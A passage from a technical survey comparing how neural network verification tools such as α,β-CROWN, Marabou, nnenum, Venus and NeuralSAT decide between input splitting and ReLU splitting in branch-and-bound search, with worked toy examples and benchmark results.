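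VeriNet is harder to classify. In 2021 and 2022 its developers mentioned "adaptive node splitting" and a newer heuristic that also accounts for how a split affects the bounds of later neurons. In the thesis behind the tool, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, Henriksen (2019) explains that adaptive refinement aims to split the nodes with the greatest effect on the output bounds. The thesis is about large networks with high-dimensional inputs, so "nodes" probably means hidden neurons. But the term can include inputs, as it does in Lu and Kumar's score, and VeriNet also entered ACAS Xu and other low-dimensional benchmarks. The public code can't settle what VeriNet did in the 2022 run, because the developers state that the version they entered is not public.

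FastBATLLNN avoids the choice by handling only one architecture, the two-level lattice network. It verifies a network by listing the regions that flat boundaries create in the input space. For a fixed number of inputs, its running time is polynomial in the number of neurons, because low dimension limits how many regions the boundaries can create. This gives its developers a good reason for their method, but only for two-level lattice networks.

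### Missing statements and tools that never split

Vibecheck, which took second place in 2026, is the most successful tool whose developers don't say what it splits. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. They list its methods as bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, MILP solving and a "(maybe new)" GPU branch-and-bound solver, which handles the splitting. The word "maybe" suggests that they hadn't yet worked out how their solver relates to published ones.

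The developers of three other newcomers in 2026 also don't say whether their tools split inputs or ReLUs. ACT's developers describe branch and bound and name several sources for its search design, but they don't say which variable it splits. Bright's developers stress that users can add their own branching heuristics. They cite the β-CROWN paper for their bounding method, which suggests that Bright splits ReLUs, since β-CROWN's multipliers exist to handle ReLU splits. They also write that Bright can pass subproblems to a mixed-integer solver "under certain conditions", but they don't give the conditions. n2v, the successor to NNV, offers exact and approximate analysis with star sets, so it presumably splits sets at ReLUs for exact analysis.

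Some older entries are no clearer. NV.jl is a collection of published algorithms, and its developers don't say which one they ran. Debona's team gives a precise rule for choosing bounds, but not for choosing splits. Their tool computes the faster bounds first and uses the slower ones only if the faster ones fail. Some teams probably had an equally simple rule for the kind of split and left it out.

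Four tools do no branching, according to their descriptions. DNNF and CGDTest only search for counterexamples. SobolBox samples the input space, then refines the most promising points, and its "holds" answers are not proofs. SuperSimple looks for a counterexample, computes bounds without splitting, and returns "unknown" if neither step gives an answer. Its developer intended it partly as a baseline for finding benchmarks that are too easy. Any instance it solves can be decided without a split, so it can also identify instances that are useless for comparing selection rules.

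The table covers the 23 tools whose developers' descriptions are the main evidence. It leaves out α,β-CROWN, Venus, nnenum, Marabou, NeuralSAT and CORA. "Not stated" means the tool may split, but its developers don't name the kind of split or the rule.

| Tool | Years | Kinds of split | Type of rule | Reason stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL | 2021 | Inputs or ReLUs | Threshold on input dimension, no number; may be hand-set | No |
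| MN-BaB | 2022 | Inputs, ReLUs, or left to a MILP solver | Hand-set | In its paper |
| PyRAT | 2023–2026 | Inputs; also ReLUs from 2024 | Threshold on size, no number; may be hand-set | In its paper |
| NNV | 2021, 2023–2026 | ReLUs in exact analysis (implied) | Not stated; analysis method hand-set from 2024 | No |
| ERAN | 2021 | Not stated; MILP solver splits some ReLUs | Not stated | No |
| VERAPAK | 2022 | Inputs | Fixed; granularity hand-set | No |
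| Agate | 2026 | Inputs | Fixed | No |
| PeregriNN | 2022 | ReLUs | Fixed | No |
| NeVer2 | 2024 | ReLUs | Fixed | No |
| VeriNet | 2021–2022 | "Nodes", probably ReLUs | Not stated | No |
| FastBATLLNN | 2022–2023 | Neither; lists regions | Fixed | Yes, for one architecture |
| ACT, Bright, n2v, Vibecheck | 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| AVeriNN, Debona, NV.jl, RPM | 2021–2022 | Not stated | Not stated | No |
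| CGDTest, DNNF, SobolBox, SuperSimple | 2021–2026 | None | Does not split | Not applicable |

### When input dimension and network size disagree

OVAL's developers base the choice on input dimension, while PyRAT's competition descriptions refer to the size of the network and the problem. These criteria usually lead to the same choice, because image classifiers tend to have many inputs and many neurons. But some benchmarks combine few inputs with a large network. In the 2026 competition, the two-level lattice networks have two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, and the image-generating networks of the cGAN benchmark have five inputs and up to 68 million. Under OVAL's criterion, both should clearly get input splits. Under PyRAT's, the lattice networks could get either kind of split, because they are small problems but large ReLU networks.

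In 2022 the VeriNet team proposed a benchmark that tests an image classifier against smooth changes in brightness across the picture, known as a bias field. The team placed an extra layer in front of the classifier that turns 16 parameters into the altered image, so the network to be verified has only 16 inputs but about 45,000 neurons. The worst-case estimate clearly favours input splitting here. With a ratio cw/m of 4, the limit for input splitting is 4^16 = 2^32 boxes, so ReLU splitting has the smaller limit only if fewer than 32 ReLUs are unstable. Even with a ratio of 4,096, the two limits are equal at only 192 unstable ReLUs.

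Network size is a doubtful criterion because a larger network probably has more unstable ReLUs but can also have looser bounds. Both kinds of splitting may therefore become harder, so size alone doesn't favour either. Input dimension is a more clearly justified criterion, and the MN-BaB and PyRAT papers both give it. No team mentions the number of unstable ReLUs or the margin by which a property holds when explaining how it chooses the kind of split.

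Developers who choose one kind of split for a whole benchmark cannot adjust even for differences in input dimension between instances. In the 2022 VGGNet16 benchmark, the input dimension ranges from one to about 95,000, according to Müller and colleagues. If MN-BaB's developers chose one mode for that benchmark, as their description suggests, MN-BaB used the same kind of split on the instances at both extremes.

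## How α,β-CROWN is configured

α,β-CROWN also gets its kind of split in advance, from a configuration file, and the file for ACAS Xu shows in detail what its developers set by hand. Their competition descriptions are less informative. In the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues, the team lists linear bound propagation, branch and bound with β-CROWN, cutting planes, and mixed-integer programming "for smaller networks". It doesn't list input splitting, although the team's 2023 file for ACAS Xu turns it on.

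### The option for input splitting

According to the instructions published with *β-CROWN*, a YAML file holds all the verifier's parameters, and the user gives the file's name on the command line. Turning on the option bab.branching.input_split.enable makes the search split inputs instead of activations, the network's nonlinear units. In the option's name, "bab" stands for branch and bound, and the dots mark levels of nesting in the file. Splitting activations means ReLU splits in a ReLU network, and for other units the tool can split the incoming value at a point other than zero.

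MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a worked example for the tool's MATLAB interface, tells users to set the option to true to use input splitting. This implies that the option is off by default in MATLAB, but the example doesn't give the default in the original program.

The ACAS Xu configuration file is called acasxu.yaml and sits in a folder called vnncomp23, so the developers evidently wrote it for that benchmark in the 2023 competition. The team's execution script has to pair each instance with a configuration file. The file's name suggests that the script does this by benchmark name, which would make the pairing a hand-set rule. The script could instead use a property of the instance, such as the number of inputs that vary.

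*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), which describes an extension of α,β-CROWN, also treats the kind of split as a property of the benchmark. It groups the test problems into those "commonly solved with the input BaB procedure" and those for activation splits, and for the competition benchmarks it uses the same configurations as α,β-CROWN's competition entries. The paper gives no rule for sorting new problems.

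Neither this paper nor the team's competition descriptions mention a release that turns input splitting on automatically, though the code could still contain such a feature. If it doesn't, a user with a new problem would have to know which kind of split to request.

It is also unclear whether the tool can alternate between input and activation splits in one search. In 2025 the team mentioned branching on both inputs and activations, but this could refer to two separate modes. A comment in Zhou and colleagues' pseudocode for the activation search allows an "Activation split or input split" at the splitting step. But their explanation of that step covers only activation splits, and none of their experiments mixes the two. The code may have options for alternating, but nothing in these sources shows that a competition configuration used them.

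The α,β-CROWN team keeps its 2026 competition entry in a separate repository and asks people to use the main version for anything except reproducing the competition results. Kaulen and colleagues note that participants chose their tools' parameters before the organisers released the final test sets. The developers could therefore tune a configuration file to a benchmark, but not to the instances in the final run.

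### The ACAS Xu configuration

MathWorks reproduces the 2023 file option by option. With these options, α,β-CROWN skips the usual first attempt to prove the property without splitting, and starts by splitting inputs in batches of up to 1,000 boxes. At first it uses the settings that take the least compute. It bounds outputs with CROWN, which computes linear bounds with fixed slopes, and chooses which input to split with a method called "naive", which presumably picks the one with the widest range.

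Two of the settings are "patience" values, which delay a change until the search has run for some time. MathWorks doesn't define the unit, but it is probably rounds of splitting. After 20 rounds, the tool starts using a score called "sb" to choose which input to split. It also switches to α-CROWN, which tightens the bound by adjusting the slopes α of the lower lines over ten optimisation steps. After 80 rounds, it starts running an attack, which searches directly for a counterexample instead of computing bounds.

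| Point in the search | Kind of split | Choice of input | Bounds | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Inputs | Naive | CROWN | No |
| After 20 rounds | Inputs | "sb" score | α-CROWN | No |
| After 80 rounds | Inputs | "sb" score | α-CROWN | Yes |

The tool adapts to the instance here, because easy problems finish before the slower methods start. But it changes only the bounds and which input it splits, and it keeps splitting inputs however badly the search is going.

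The two-ReLU network from the worst-case analysis shows how this can fail. For the claim f ≤ 2, input splitting never finishes, and none of the three changes would help. The slopes α affect only the lower lines of the ReLUs, while an upper limit on f depends only on the upper lines, so α-CROWN gives the same bound as CROWN. A better score can't find a better input to cut than x₁. The attack finds no counterexample because the claim is true. Switching to ReLU splits would end the search with three leaves. In principle, the patience mechanism could trigger this switch, since after 20 rounds the tool could count the boxes it has settled and the ReLUs still unstable in the rest.

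With batches of 1,000, the tool can examine at most 20,000 boxes before the first change and 80,000 before the attack. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, α,β-CROWN without their extension needed an average of 12,615 subproblems for the easier ACAS Xu instances, so many of these could finish using only the faster bounds under the 2023 settings. However, the experiments probably used larger batches. One hard instance took 5.47 million subproblems and 19 seconds, or about 285 batches a second at 1,000 per batch. That seems too fast for ten steps of α-CROWN per batch, so the team had probably changed the file since 2023.

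The settings also depend on how the benchmark scales its inputs. MathWorks warns that they are intended for the competition's version of the ACAS Xu networks, and rescales its own copy to match before using them. Scaling could matter, for example, under a rule that always cuts the widest input. In the original units, the distance to the other aircraft has a range of 60,261, the two speeds have ranges of 1,100 and 1,200, and the two angles have a range of about 6.3. If every input covered its full range, the tool would halve the distance six times before it cut a speed, and 14 times before it cut an angle, regardless of how much each input affects the output. Dividing each input by its range removes this bias. The MathWorks example is a modest test of the settings, since it checks one property on one network, but it shows that reusing them can take preparation even on ACAS Xu.

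### Does one threshold reproduce the choices?

The table lists the number of varying inputs, where the competition reports give it, and the kind of split α,β-CROWN uses. A dash means neither Zhou and colleagues nor MathWorks gives the setting. The last two columns show what the tool would do if it split inputs whenever at most 10 inputs varied, or whenever at most 400 did.

| Benchmark | Varying inputs | α,β-CROWN's setting | Cut-off of 10 | Cut-off of 400 |
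|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | – | Inputs | Inputs |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | – | Inputs | Inputs |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | Inputs | Inputs | Inputs |
| cGAN | 5 | – | Inputs | Inputs |
| Cersyve | 2 to 6 | – | Inputs | Inputs |
| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | Inputs, for the related LSNC | Inputs | Inputs |
| CIFAR bias field | 16 | – | ReLUs | Inputs |
| SafeNLP | 30 | – | ReLUs | Inputs |
| SAT-ReLU | 2 to 100 | – | Depends on instance | Inputs |
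| NN4Sys | 1 to 308 | Inputs | Depends on instance | Inputs |
| oval22, CIFAR-10 ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | ReLUs | ReLUs | ReLUs |
| Vision transformer | 3,072 | Activations | Activations | Activations |
| TinyImageNet | Over 9,000 | ReLUs | ReLUs | ReLUs |

A single threshold on the number of inputs reproduces α,β-CROWN's choice between input and ReLU splitting on every benchmark where its setting is known. Any cut-off from 308 to 3,071 inputs works, and the range is this wide because none of these benchmarks has an input count between those two numbers. A cut-off of 10 or 20 would fail on NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks used inside computer systems, because it would assign ReLU splitting to the instances with more inputs than that. NN4Sys is the only known exception to the idea that α,β-CROWN uses input splitting only when there are a handful of inputs.

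Even that exception is weaker than it looks, because the setting could have been a good choice for most of the benchmark and irrelevant or harmful for the rest. For 308 inputs and a ratio cw/m of 4, the worst-case estimate is 2^616 boxes, so input splitting should be a very poor choice if those instances need much splitting. Without clipping, the tool solved 194 NN4Sys instances with about 4.4 million subproblems in total, but Zhou and colleagues don't break this figure down by input dimension. The largest instances may need few splits or none, or they may time out.

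The CIFAR bias field benchmark, SafeNLP and SAT-ReLU are the most useful test cases for a threshold because they lie between the control problems and the image problems. Their settings would show whether the developers' choices follow dimension in this middle range. With a ratio of 4, the input limit for SafeNLP's 30 inputs is 2^60 boxes, so ReLU splitting has the smaller limit on instances with fewer than 60 unstable ReLUs. The same estimate favours input splitting for the bias field problems. SAT-ReLU has the same difficulty as VGGNet16, because one file for the whole benchmark would give every instance the same kind of split, even though the estimated limit is 16 boxes with two inputs and 2^200 with 100.

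cGAN and LinearizeNN test a different question, which is whether network size matters to the developers when there are few inputs. Both have large networks. If the team splits ReLUs on either of them, no threshold on input dimension can reproduce its choices, because ACAS Xu has about the same number of inputs and gets input splits. Zhou and colleagues write that they considered "all input benchmarks" and kept the three hardest, namely ACAS Xu, LSNC and NN4Sys. There must have been others, and the low-dimensional benchmarks in the table are the likely candidates, but the paper doesn't name them.

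For smaller networks, the team uses mixed-integer programming, which leaves the ReLU splits to a solver. These networks often have few inputs as well, so the same problem could qualify for either mixed-integer programming or input splitting. The ACAS Xu configuration file specifies input splitting for that benchmark but gives no general criterion for choosing between the two.

### Reusing the bounds to shrink the problem

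Clip-and-Verify changes what happens after a split. When α,β-CROWN bounds a subproblem, it computes a linear function a·x + c that is nowhere above the network's output in the box. If the resulting bound was inconclusive, the tool used to split the subproblem and throw the function away, as the slides for α,β-CROWN Team at UIUC's *Clip and Verify* point out. Zhou and colleagues keep it. The property already holds at every point where a·x + c is positive, so a counterexample can exist only where

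a·x + c ≤ 0.

An activation split gives a similar constraint. Suppose the tool fixes a ReLU as off, so its incoming value z is at most zero, and bound propagation has found a linear function g·x + h that is never above z. Every input in that part then satisfies g·x + h ≤ 0. The constraint is exact for a ReLU in the first layer, but for a later one, g·x + h may be well below z, so the constraint can let in points where the ReLU is on.

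The tool can use these constraints in two ways. The first, relaxed clipping, cuts the input box down to the smallest box that contains every point satisfying a given constraint. For an input with a positive coefficient aᵢ, the new upper limit is

xᵢ ≤ (−c − Σ min(aⱼxⱼ)) / aᵢ,

where the sum runs over the other inputs and each minimum is over the current box. A negative coefficient gives a new lower limit instead. This takes very little computation, and the tool can then recompute the bounds throughout the network from the linear functions it has stored. In one example that Zhou and colleagues give, with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, recomputing the bounds this way takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a full pass of bound propagation.

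In the two-ReLU network, clipping reduces the number of bound computations that input splitting needs. For the claim f ≤ 2.5, the first bound is f ≤ 2 + x₁, which proves the claim wherever x₁ ≤ 0.5. The tool cuts x₁ at zero, discards the left half and shrinks the right half to 0.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1. The bound there is 2.4, so the search ends after two bound computations. Ordinary halving needs three leaves and five bound computations. For f ≤ 2.05, clipping reduces the number from 13 to six.

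Even with clipping, input splitting never finishes proving f ≤ 2. The first bound proves the claim only for x₁ ≤ 0, the second for x₁ ≤ 0.5, and the third for x₁ ≤ 0.75. Each time, clipping removes exactly the half that ordinary splitting would have settled. Clipping lets the tool prove a claim with a small margin using fewer subproblems, but when the margin is zero, the tool still has to split a ReLU.

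The second method, complete clipping, recomputes a neuron's range subject to the constraints, without changing the input box. With one constraint, the only unknown is a multiplier β ≥ 0 like the one in β-CROWN. The bound is piecewise linear in β, so the tool finds the best β exactly by sorting the points where the slope changes. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time, which gives a valid range but not always the tightest one.

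In the toy network from the first section, suppose x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and both inputs lie between −2 and 2. Either input can still take any value in its range, so relaxed clipping changes nothing. Complete clipping lowers the upper bound on −x₁ − x₂ to zero, so the second ReLU is off. Even plain interval arithmetic then gives the bound of −4 after one ReLU split.

Zhou and colleagues use a different example, with output ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), where

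z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7.

Here x₁ lies between −1 and 2, x₂ lies between −2 and 1, and the tool must prove that the output is never negative. Initially z₂ ranges from −13 to 5. If the tool fixes the first ReLU as off, the constraint z₁ ≤ 0 forces x₁ to be at most 1 and x₂ to be at least 5/7. In that smaller box z₂ is at most −19/7, so the second ReLU is off too, and the output is exactly 0. Zhou and colleagues get −2 at this step because they keep a sloping line for the first ReLU instead of setting its output to 0. Complete clipping gives the exact maximum of z₂, which is −3.

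A β multiplier on the output alone would not settle this case, because the best bound it can give is −25/9. The upper line for the second ReLU would still use the old range from −13 to 5. Zhou and colleagues say existing implementations work this way because optimising the range of every hidden neuron takes too much computation. Input splits already tighten the bounds at every layer, and clipping gives ReLU splits part of that advantage.

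### Results for each kind of search

On benchmarks with input splits, Zhou and colleagues compared the number of subproblems with and without clipping.

| Benchmark | Subproblems without clipping | With relaxed clipping | With complete clipping | Time without, relaxed, complete (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 115, 98, 84 |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 281, 150, 169 |
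| NN4Sys | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,581, 1,166, 2,846 |

The figures for relaxed clipping are from the version that clips after each split instead of before, which gave slightly better results on all three benchmarks. Complete clipping always needs the fewest subproblems, but on NN4Sys it takes almost twice as long as no clipping. The best clipping method therefore also depends on the benchmark, so developers have one more setting to choose by hand.

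With clipping, the number of solved instances stayed at 40 on LSNC and 194 on NN4Sys, and rose from 138 to 139 on ACAS Xu. The extra instance, number 65, timed out without clipping and took between 7 and 9 seconds with it. The time for number 73 fell from 19 seconds to about 3. These two instances account for nearly all the time saved on ACAS Xu, since the others took about a second each with or without clipping. The total of 281 seconds appears to include a two-minute timeout on number 65. A configuration file chosen for the whole benchmark can therefore look excellent on average even when the choice of split matters on only one or two instances.

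Clipping made more difference on the harder control problems, which Zhou and colleagues took from earlier work on stability. One of these, for a quadrotor drone moving in two dimensions, has six inputs. Without clipping, the tool failed to finish in three days. With complete clipping, it finished in about 22 hours and needed 1.1 billion subproblems, roughly the number of boxes produced by cutting each input into 32 pieces. Six inputs is well below any plausible cut-off for input splitting, yet input splitting came close to failing. The team doesn't report a run with activation splits, so it isn't known whether they would have done better.

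With ReLU splits and β-CROWN bounding, clipping increased the number of verified instances from 119 to 126 on CIFAR-100 and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet. The average number of subproblems per verified instance fell by 90% and 77%, respectively. On the vision transformer, where the tool also splits other nonlinear units, the share of instances verified rose from 59% to 61%, and the average time halved. Each version's averages cover only the instances it verified, so the comparisons are between slightly different sets.

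### What clipping changes about the choice

The reductions are large for both kinds of split, so they don't show that clipping favours either one. Zhou and colleagues never run both kinds on the same benchmark, and because they reuse the competition configurations, they keep choices that the developers made before clipping existed. Reductions of 96% on LSNC and 90% on CIFAR-100 could easily change when one kind of split is better than the other, but an experiment that changes only the clipping can't show when that is.

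Relaxed clipping should help more when there are few inputs. Suppose d inputs each range over [−1, 1] and the constraint is that their sum is at most −s. Relaxed clipping lowers the upper limit of each input to d − 1 − s, which narrows the range only if s is greater than d − 2. With two inputs, any positive s is enough. With 3,072 inputs, s has to exceed 3,070, and the constraint can't be satisfied at all once s exceeds 3,072. Real constraints have unequal coefficients, so the ranges of a few influential inputs may still shrink, but a single constraint generally does little to narrow the range of any one input among thousands. Complete clipping doesn't have this weakness because it works on the neurons' ranges directly, and Zhou and colleagues rely on it for the large image networks. Relaxed clipping therefore adds to the case for input splitting when there are few inputs, while complete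 clipping can help with either input or ReLU splitting.

Zhou and colleagues' argument about the amount of search applies only to ReLU splits. Stabilising ten ReLUs through tighter ranges divides the limit on the number of on/off patterns by 1,024. They give no corresponding limit for input splits, so we can't use their argument to compare the two. It explains why clipping should save work after someone has chosen the kind of split.

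Complete clipping brings the tool closer to having the scores it would need to choose between input and ReLU splitting by comparing them. Recomputing the range of every neuron can take too long, so the tool ranks unstable neurons with part of BaBSR, the ReLU splitting score from Bunel and colleagues, and tightens only the best candidates. Tightening the top 20 neurons per layer gave the shortest times in tests on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, while tightening all of them worked best on LSNC. When an input search has too many unstable neurons to tighten them all, the tool has to rank them as well as choose an input to split. It can therefore have scores for both inputs and ReLUs on the same subproblem, but it uses the ReLU scores only to decide which ranges to tighten.

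## How Venus, nnenum, Marabou, NeuralSAT and CORA decide

Of these five verifiers, only CORA scores inputs and ReLUs on a common scale and splits whichever scores higher. nnenum splits at ReLUs and has no published method for choosing any other split. Venus uses a mixed-integer solver that branches on ReLUs. NeuralSAT splits inputs on problems that its developers call small, and Marabou can split an input when its ReLU search runs out of time. The developers explain most of these designs but publish very few supporting measurements.

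### nnenum follows the order of the network

nnenum, from Stony Brook University, pushes sets of values through the network instead of computing a lower bound on one output. According to its team's description in Kaulen and colleagues' 2025 report, the core method is reachability analysis with star sets, the convex sets that NNV also uses. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* describes the underlying procedure, which works roughly as follows.

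1. Start with the whole input region and apply the first layer's weights to it.
2. Take the ReLUs of that layer one at a time. If the set lies entirely on one side of z = 0, the ReLU is linear there and the set stays whole.
3. If the set lies on both sides, cut it at z = 0 and continue with each piece separately.
4. Repeat for every layer, then check whether any of the final sets contains a forbidden output.

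Here the layout of the network determines which ReLU comes next, so the basic procedure doesn't need a heuristic for choosing neurons or the kind of split.

On the two-ReLU network from the worst-case analysis, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the procedure first cuts the input square along the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0, then cuts each half along x₁ = x₂. On the four resulting triangles, f equals 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 0. It is at most 2 on each, so four pieces are enough to prove f ≤ 2, a claim on which input splitting never finishes. Three are enough, as before, if the tool bounds the half where the first ReLU is off instead of cutting it. nnenum's "multiple levels of abstraction" can avoid cuts in this way, since a piece needs no further cuts once an approximation settles it.

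*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced NeuralSAT, cites nnenum and Marabou as verifiers that implement input splitting, but the nnenum team doesn't mention input splitting in its 2025 description or in the 2026 one that Ladner and colleagues reproduce. The NeuralSAT paper might be referring to an option in an older version, or to the fact that every ReLU cut also divides the input region, as the triangles show, although that cut is slanted and not at the midpoint of one input. Nothing suggests that nnenum chooses between the two kinds of split.

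Having few inputs still helps a tool that splits on ReLUs, such as nnenum, because the ReLU boundaries can divide a low-dimensional space into only a limited number of regions, and a star set that becomes empty drops out of the search. In 2024, nnenum solved 185 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, according to the competition figures quoted in *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025). A method built on ReLU splits can therefore do very well on the standard input-splitting benchmark. But nnenum solved only 18 of the 32 two-level lattice instances, which have two inputs. Some of those networks are very large, so the computation needed to propagate each set through them may matter more than the number of sets.

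### Venus and the stability ratio

Venus, from Imperial College London, turns the network into a mixed-integer linear program. Each unstable ReLU with incoming value z between l and u gets an output a and a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

The ReLU is off when δ = 0 and on when δ = 1, so branching on δ is a ReLU split. If the solver temporarily lets δ take any value from 0 to 1, the constraints reduce to the familiar upper line.

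The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) traces Venus to its authors' earlier tool, NSVerify. NSVerify's encoding needs a user-specified constant m, and the method is sound and complete only if m is large enough. Venus computes the bounds l and u by symbolic interval propagation, which tightens the encoding.

Venus differs from the other tools in using dependencies between ReLUs, where fixing one ReLU as on or off determines the state of another. In the toy network from the first section, the two ReLUs can never both be on, so a solver can add the constraint δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1. In Bak and colleagues' 2021 report, the Venus team writes that the tool adds such constraints during the search. It also has a branching method that uses dependencies to divide the problem into subproblems "whose MILP formulations require fewer integrality constraints". Having fewer of these constraints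 helps because each 0/1 variable can double the solver's work.

The 2021 description of Venus doesn't mention input splitting. The survey's summary mentions the input alongside dependency-based pruning, which probably means input splitting. The two techniques would fit together well, because splitting the input can create new dependencies between ReLUs. In the two-ReLU network, all four on/off combinations are possible over the full square, so there are no dependencies to use. After a split restricts x₁ to be at least zero, the two incoming values add up to 2x₁ ≥ 0, so they can't both be negative. If one ReLU is strictly off, the other must then be on.

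A tool that splits inputs before calling a mixed-integer solver needs a rule for when to stop splitting. A natural rule would be to split until the stability ratio in a subproblem reaches some cut-off, then give that subproblem to the solver, because only the ReLUs that are still unstable need 0/1 variables. The Venus team's description gives neither this rule nor a cut-off, so the following examples are illustrations, not Venus's settings.

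Suppose the cut-off is one half and the claim is again f ≤ 2. If the tool always cuts x₁, both ReLUs remain unstable in the box next to x₁ = 1, however narrow it gets. The ratio there stays at zero, so the solver never receives the subproblem and the tool never finishes. If the tool instead cuts x₁ at zero, the bound of 4/3 settles the half with x₁ ≤ 0. Cutting the other half at x₂ = 0 makes one of the two ReLUs stable in each of the resulting boxes. The solver then needs one ReLU split in each of these two boxes, for a total of five leaves. Direct ReLU splitting needs three.

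The example shows that a stability cut-off also needs a depth limit, so that the tool stops cutting inputs when the cuts aren't making ReLUs stable. The choice of input also matters. Every one-step score in the worst-case analysis ranked x₁ above x₂ because cutting x₁ improves the bound more, but a cut of x₂ is needed to stabilise a ReLU next to the edge at x₁ = 1.

A ratio also doesn't measure the size of the remaining problem. On an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, a cut-off of 90% leaves at most 30 variables for the solver. Some of the NeuralSAT paper's image networks have 17,000 neurons, where the same cut-off could leave 1,700. Developers who used the ratio on both would have good reason to change the cut-off for each benchmark, so in practice they would be setting the rule by hand. A limit on the number of unstable ReLUs would avoid this problem, but it would still be unclear whether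 more input splits could ever bring an image network within the limit.

### Marabou and the time limit

Marabou's developers at Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem describe their 2022 entry, in a passage that Müller and colleagues reproduce, as using "a uniform solving strategy for a given verification query". They say it combines a convex optimisation procedure with abstract interpretation and runs in parallel using an algorithm called split-and-conquer. The word "uniform" suggests that the team did not prepare separate modes for different benchmarks, but it could mean only that the strategy stays the same within one query. Marabou ran on image classifiers and small control networks that year.

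The main search splits ReLUs. Split-and-conquer is a separate layer around this search, and *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) describes it in four steps.

1. Divide the query into sub-queries.
2. Run the solver on each one with a time limit.
3. If a sub-query reaches its limit, divide it again and give the new parts a longer limit.
4. Stop when one sub-query produces a counterexample or all of them are proved.

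The division in steps 1 and 3 can use either kind of split. Wu and colleagues define an input-based version, which fixes ReLUs indirectly through bound propagation, and a ReLU-based version, which fixes them directly. The paper on binarized networks says that splitting inputs is effective when there are "only a few input neurons" but gives no number. Its networks use sign functions, which output −1 or 1, instead of ReLUs. For these, it proposes splitting neurons in early layers, preferably those with polarity close to zero. For a neuron that ranges from l to u, polarity is (l + u)/(u − l), so a range from −2 to 2 gives 0 and a range from −1 to 3 gives 1/2. When polarity is near zero, the two parts should be about equally hard, which helps when separate processors work on them. But polarity applies only to neurons, so it can't show whether splitting an input would be better.

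In one experiment with Marabou, Elsaleh and colleagues first gave each query five seconds of ReLU splitting. If that wasn't enough, Marabou split the widest input range in half and ran the ReLU search on both parts, with a limit of 7.5 seconds each. The limit grew by a factor of 1.5 with each further input split, and the whole task had a limit of 1,200 seconds. Marabou's default settings may differ.

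Marabou therefore mixes both kinds of split, and elapsed time decides how many input splits it makes. This is an advantage over the α,β-CROWN configuration for ACAS Xu, which changes its bounds when progress is slow but never the kind of split. On the two-ReLU network, Marabou's inner search would prove f ≤ 2 with a few ReLU splits, without splitting an input. On a harder problem, input splits reduce the number of unstable ReLUs until the inner search can finish. Because the time limit grows and the ReLU search for each sub-query has at most 2^k leaves, every sub-query would eventually get enough time to finish if there were no overall timeout.

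The factor of 1.5 keeps the time lost to failed attempts moderate. If every attempt uses its full limit, each level takes three times as long as the one before, because it has twice as many boxes and each box gets 1.5 times as long. All the earlier levels together then take less than half as long as the last level. With a constant limit, they would take almost as long as the last level. But how much can be done within a time limit depends on the computer. The same problem could receive four input cuts on a slow machine and none on a fast one, so the rule's behavior on a new benchmark is harder to predict.

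Elsaleh and colleagues designed their experiment to recover some of the lost work. When Marabou finds that a combination of ReLU states cannot lead to a counterexample, it records the combination as a conflict. They prove that a conflict remains valid after any input cut, because the smaller region contains no new inputs. In the two-ReLU network, for instance, no input with the first ReLU off gives f > 2. If the search stopped there and cut x₁, both halves could begin with the first ReLU fixed on. A conflict found in one half may not hold for the whole region, because the other half may contain a counterexample with the same ReLU states.

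The test problems came from training a neural certificate, a network meant to prove that a spacecraft's docking controller reaches its target and avoids unsafe states. The docking system has four state variables. Marabou solved 189 of the 680 queries within the first five seconds, without splitting the input. On the other 491, keeping the conflicts reduced the average time from 84.1 seconds to 43.9 and raised the number solved from 489 to all 491. Even at 1,200 seconds each, the two failures account for only about five seconds of the difference in averages, so most of the reduction came from queries that both versions solved. The speed of combining input and ReLU splits therefore depends on what the tool keeps when it switches, as well as on when it switches. Discarding the conflicts may make the combination look about twice as slow as it needs to be.

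### NeuralSAT and "small" problems

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, searches over ReLU states the way a satisfiability solver searches over true and false values. It first runs two attacks that look for a counterexample. If they fail, it runs a procedure called DPLL(T), which repeats a few steps described in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024). The tool fixes the state of one ReLU, then any others that follow logically from what it has learned. It uses linear programming and approximate bounds to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If not, it identifies which decisions caused the conflict, records them as a new logical clause, and backtracks.

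All the decisions in this loop are ReLU splits. The 2023 NeuralSAT paper lists input splitting as an optimisation "to quickly deal with *small* verification problems", such as ACAS Xu. The tool divides the input region into parts, reports that the property holds if every part passes, and reports a counterexample if it finds one in any part. The paper doesn't make clear whether each part goes through the DPLL(T) search. If each part does, NeuralSAT also combines both kinds of split on small problems.

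What counts as small can't be determined from the paper's experiments. Its ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons, 13,305 parameters and five inputs. The next smallest networks, which classify handwritten digits, have at least 500 neurons, about 269,000 parameters and 784 inputs. A rule based on any one of these three quantities, with a cut-off anywhere between these values, would choose input splitting only for ACAS Xu.

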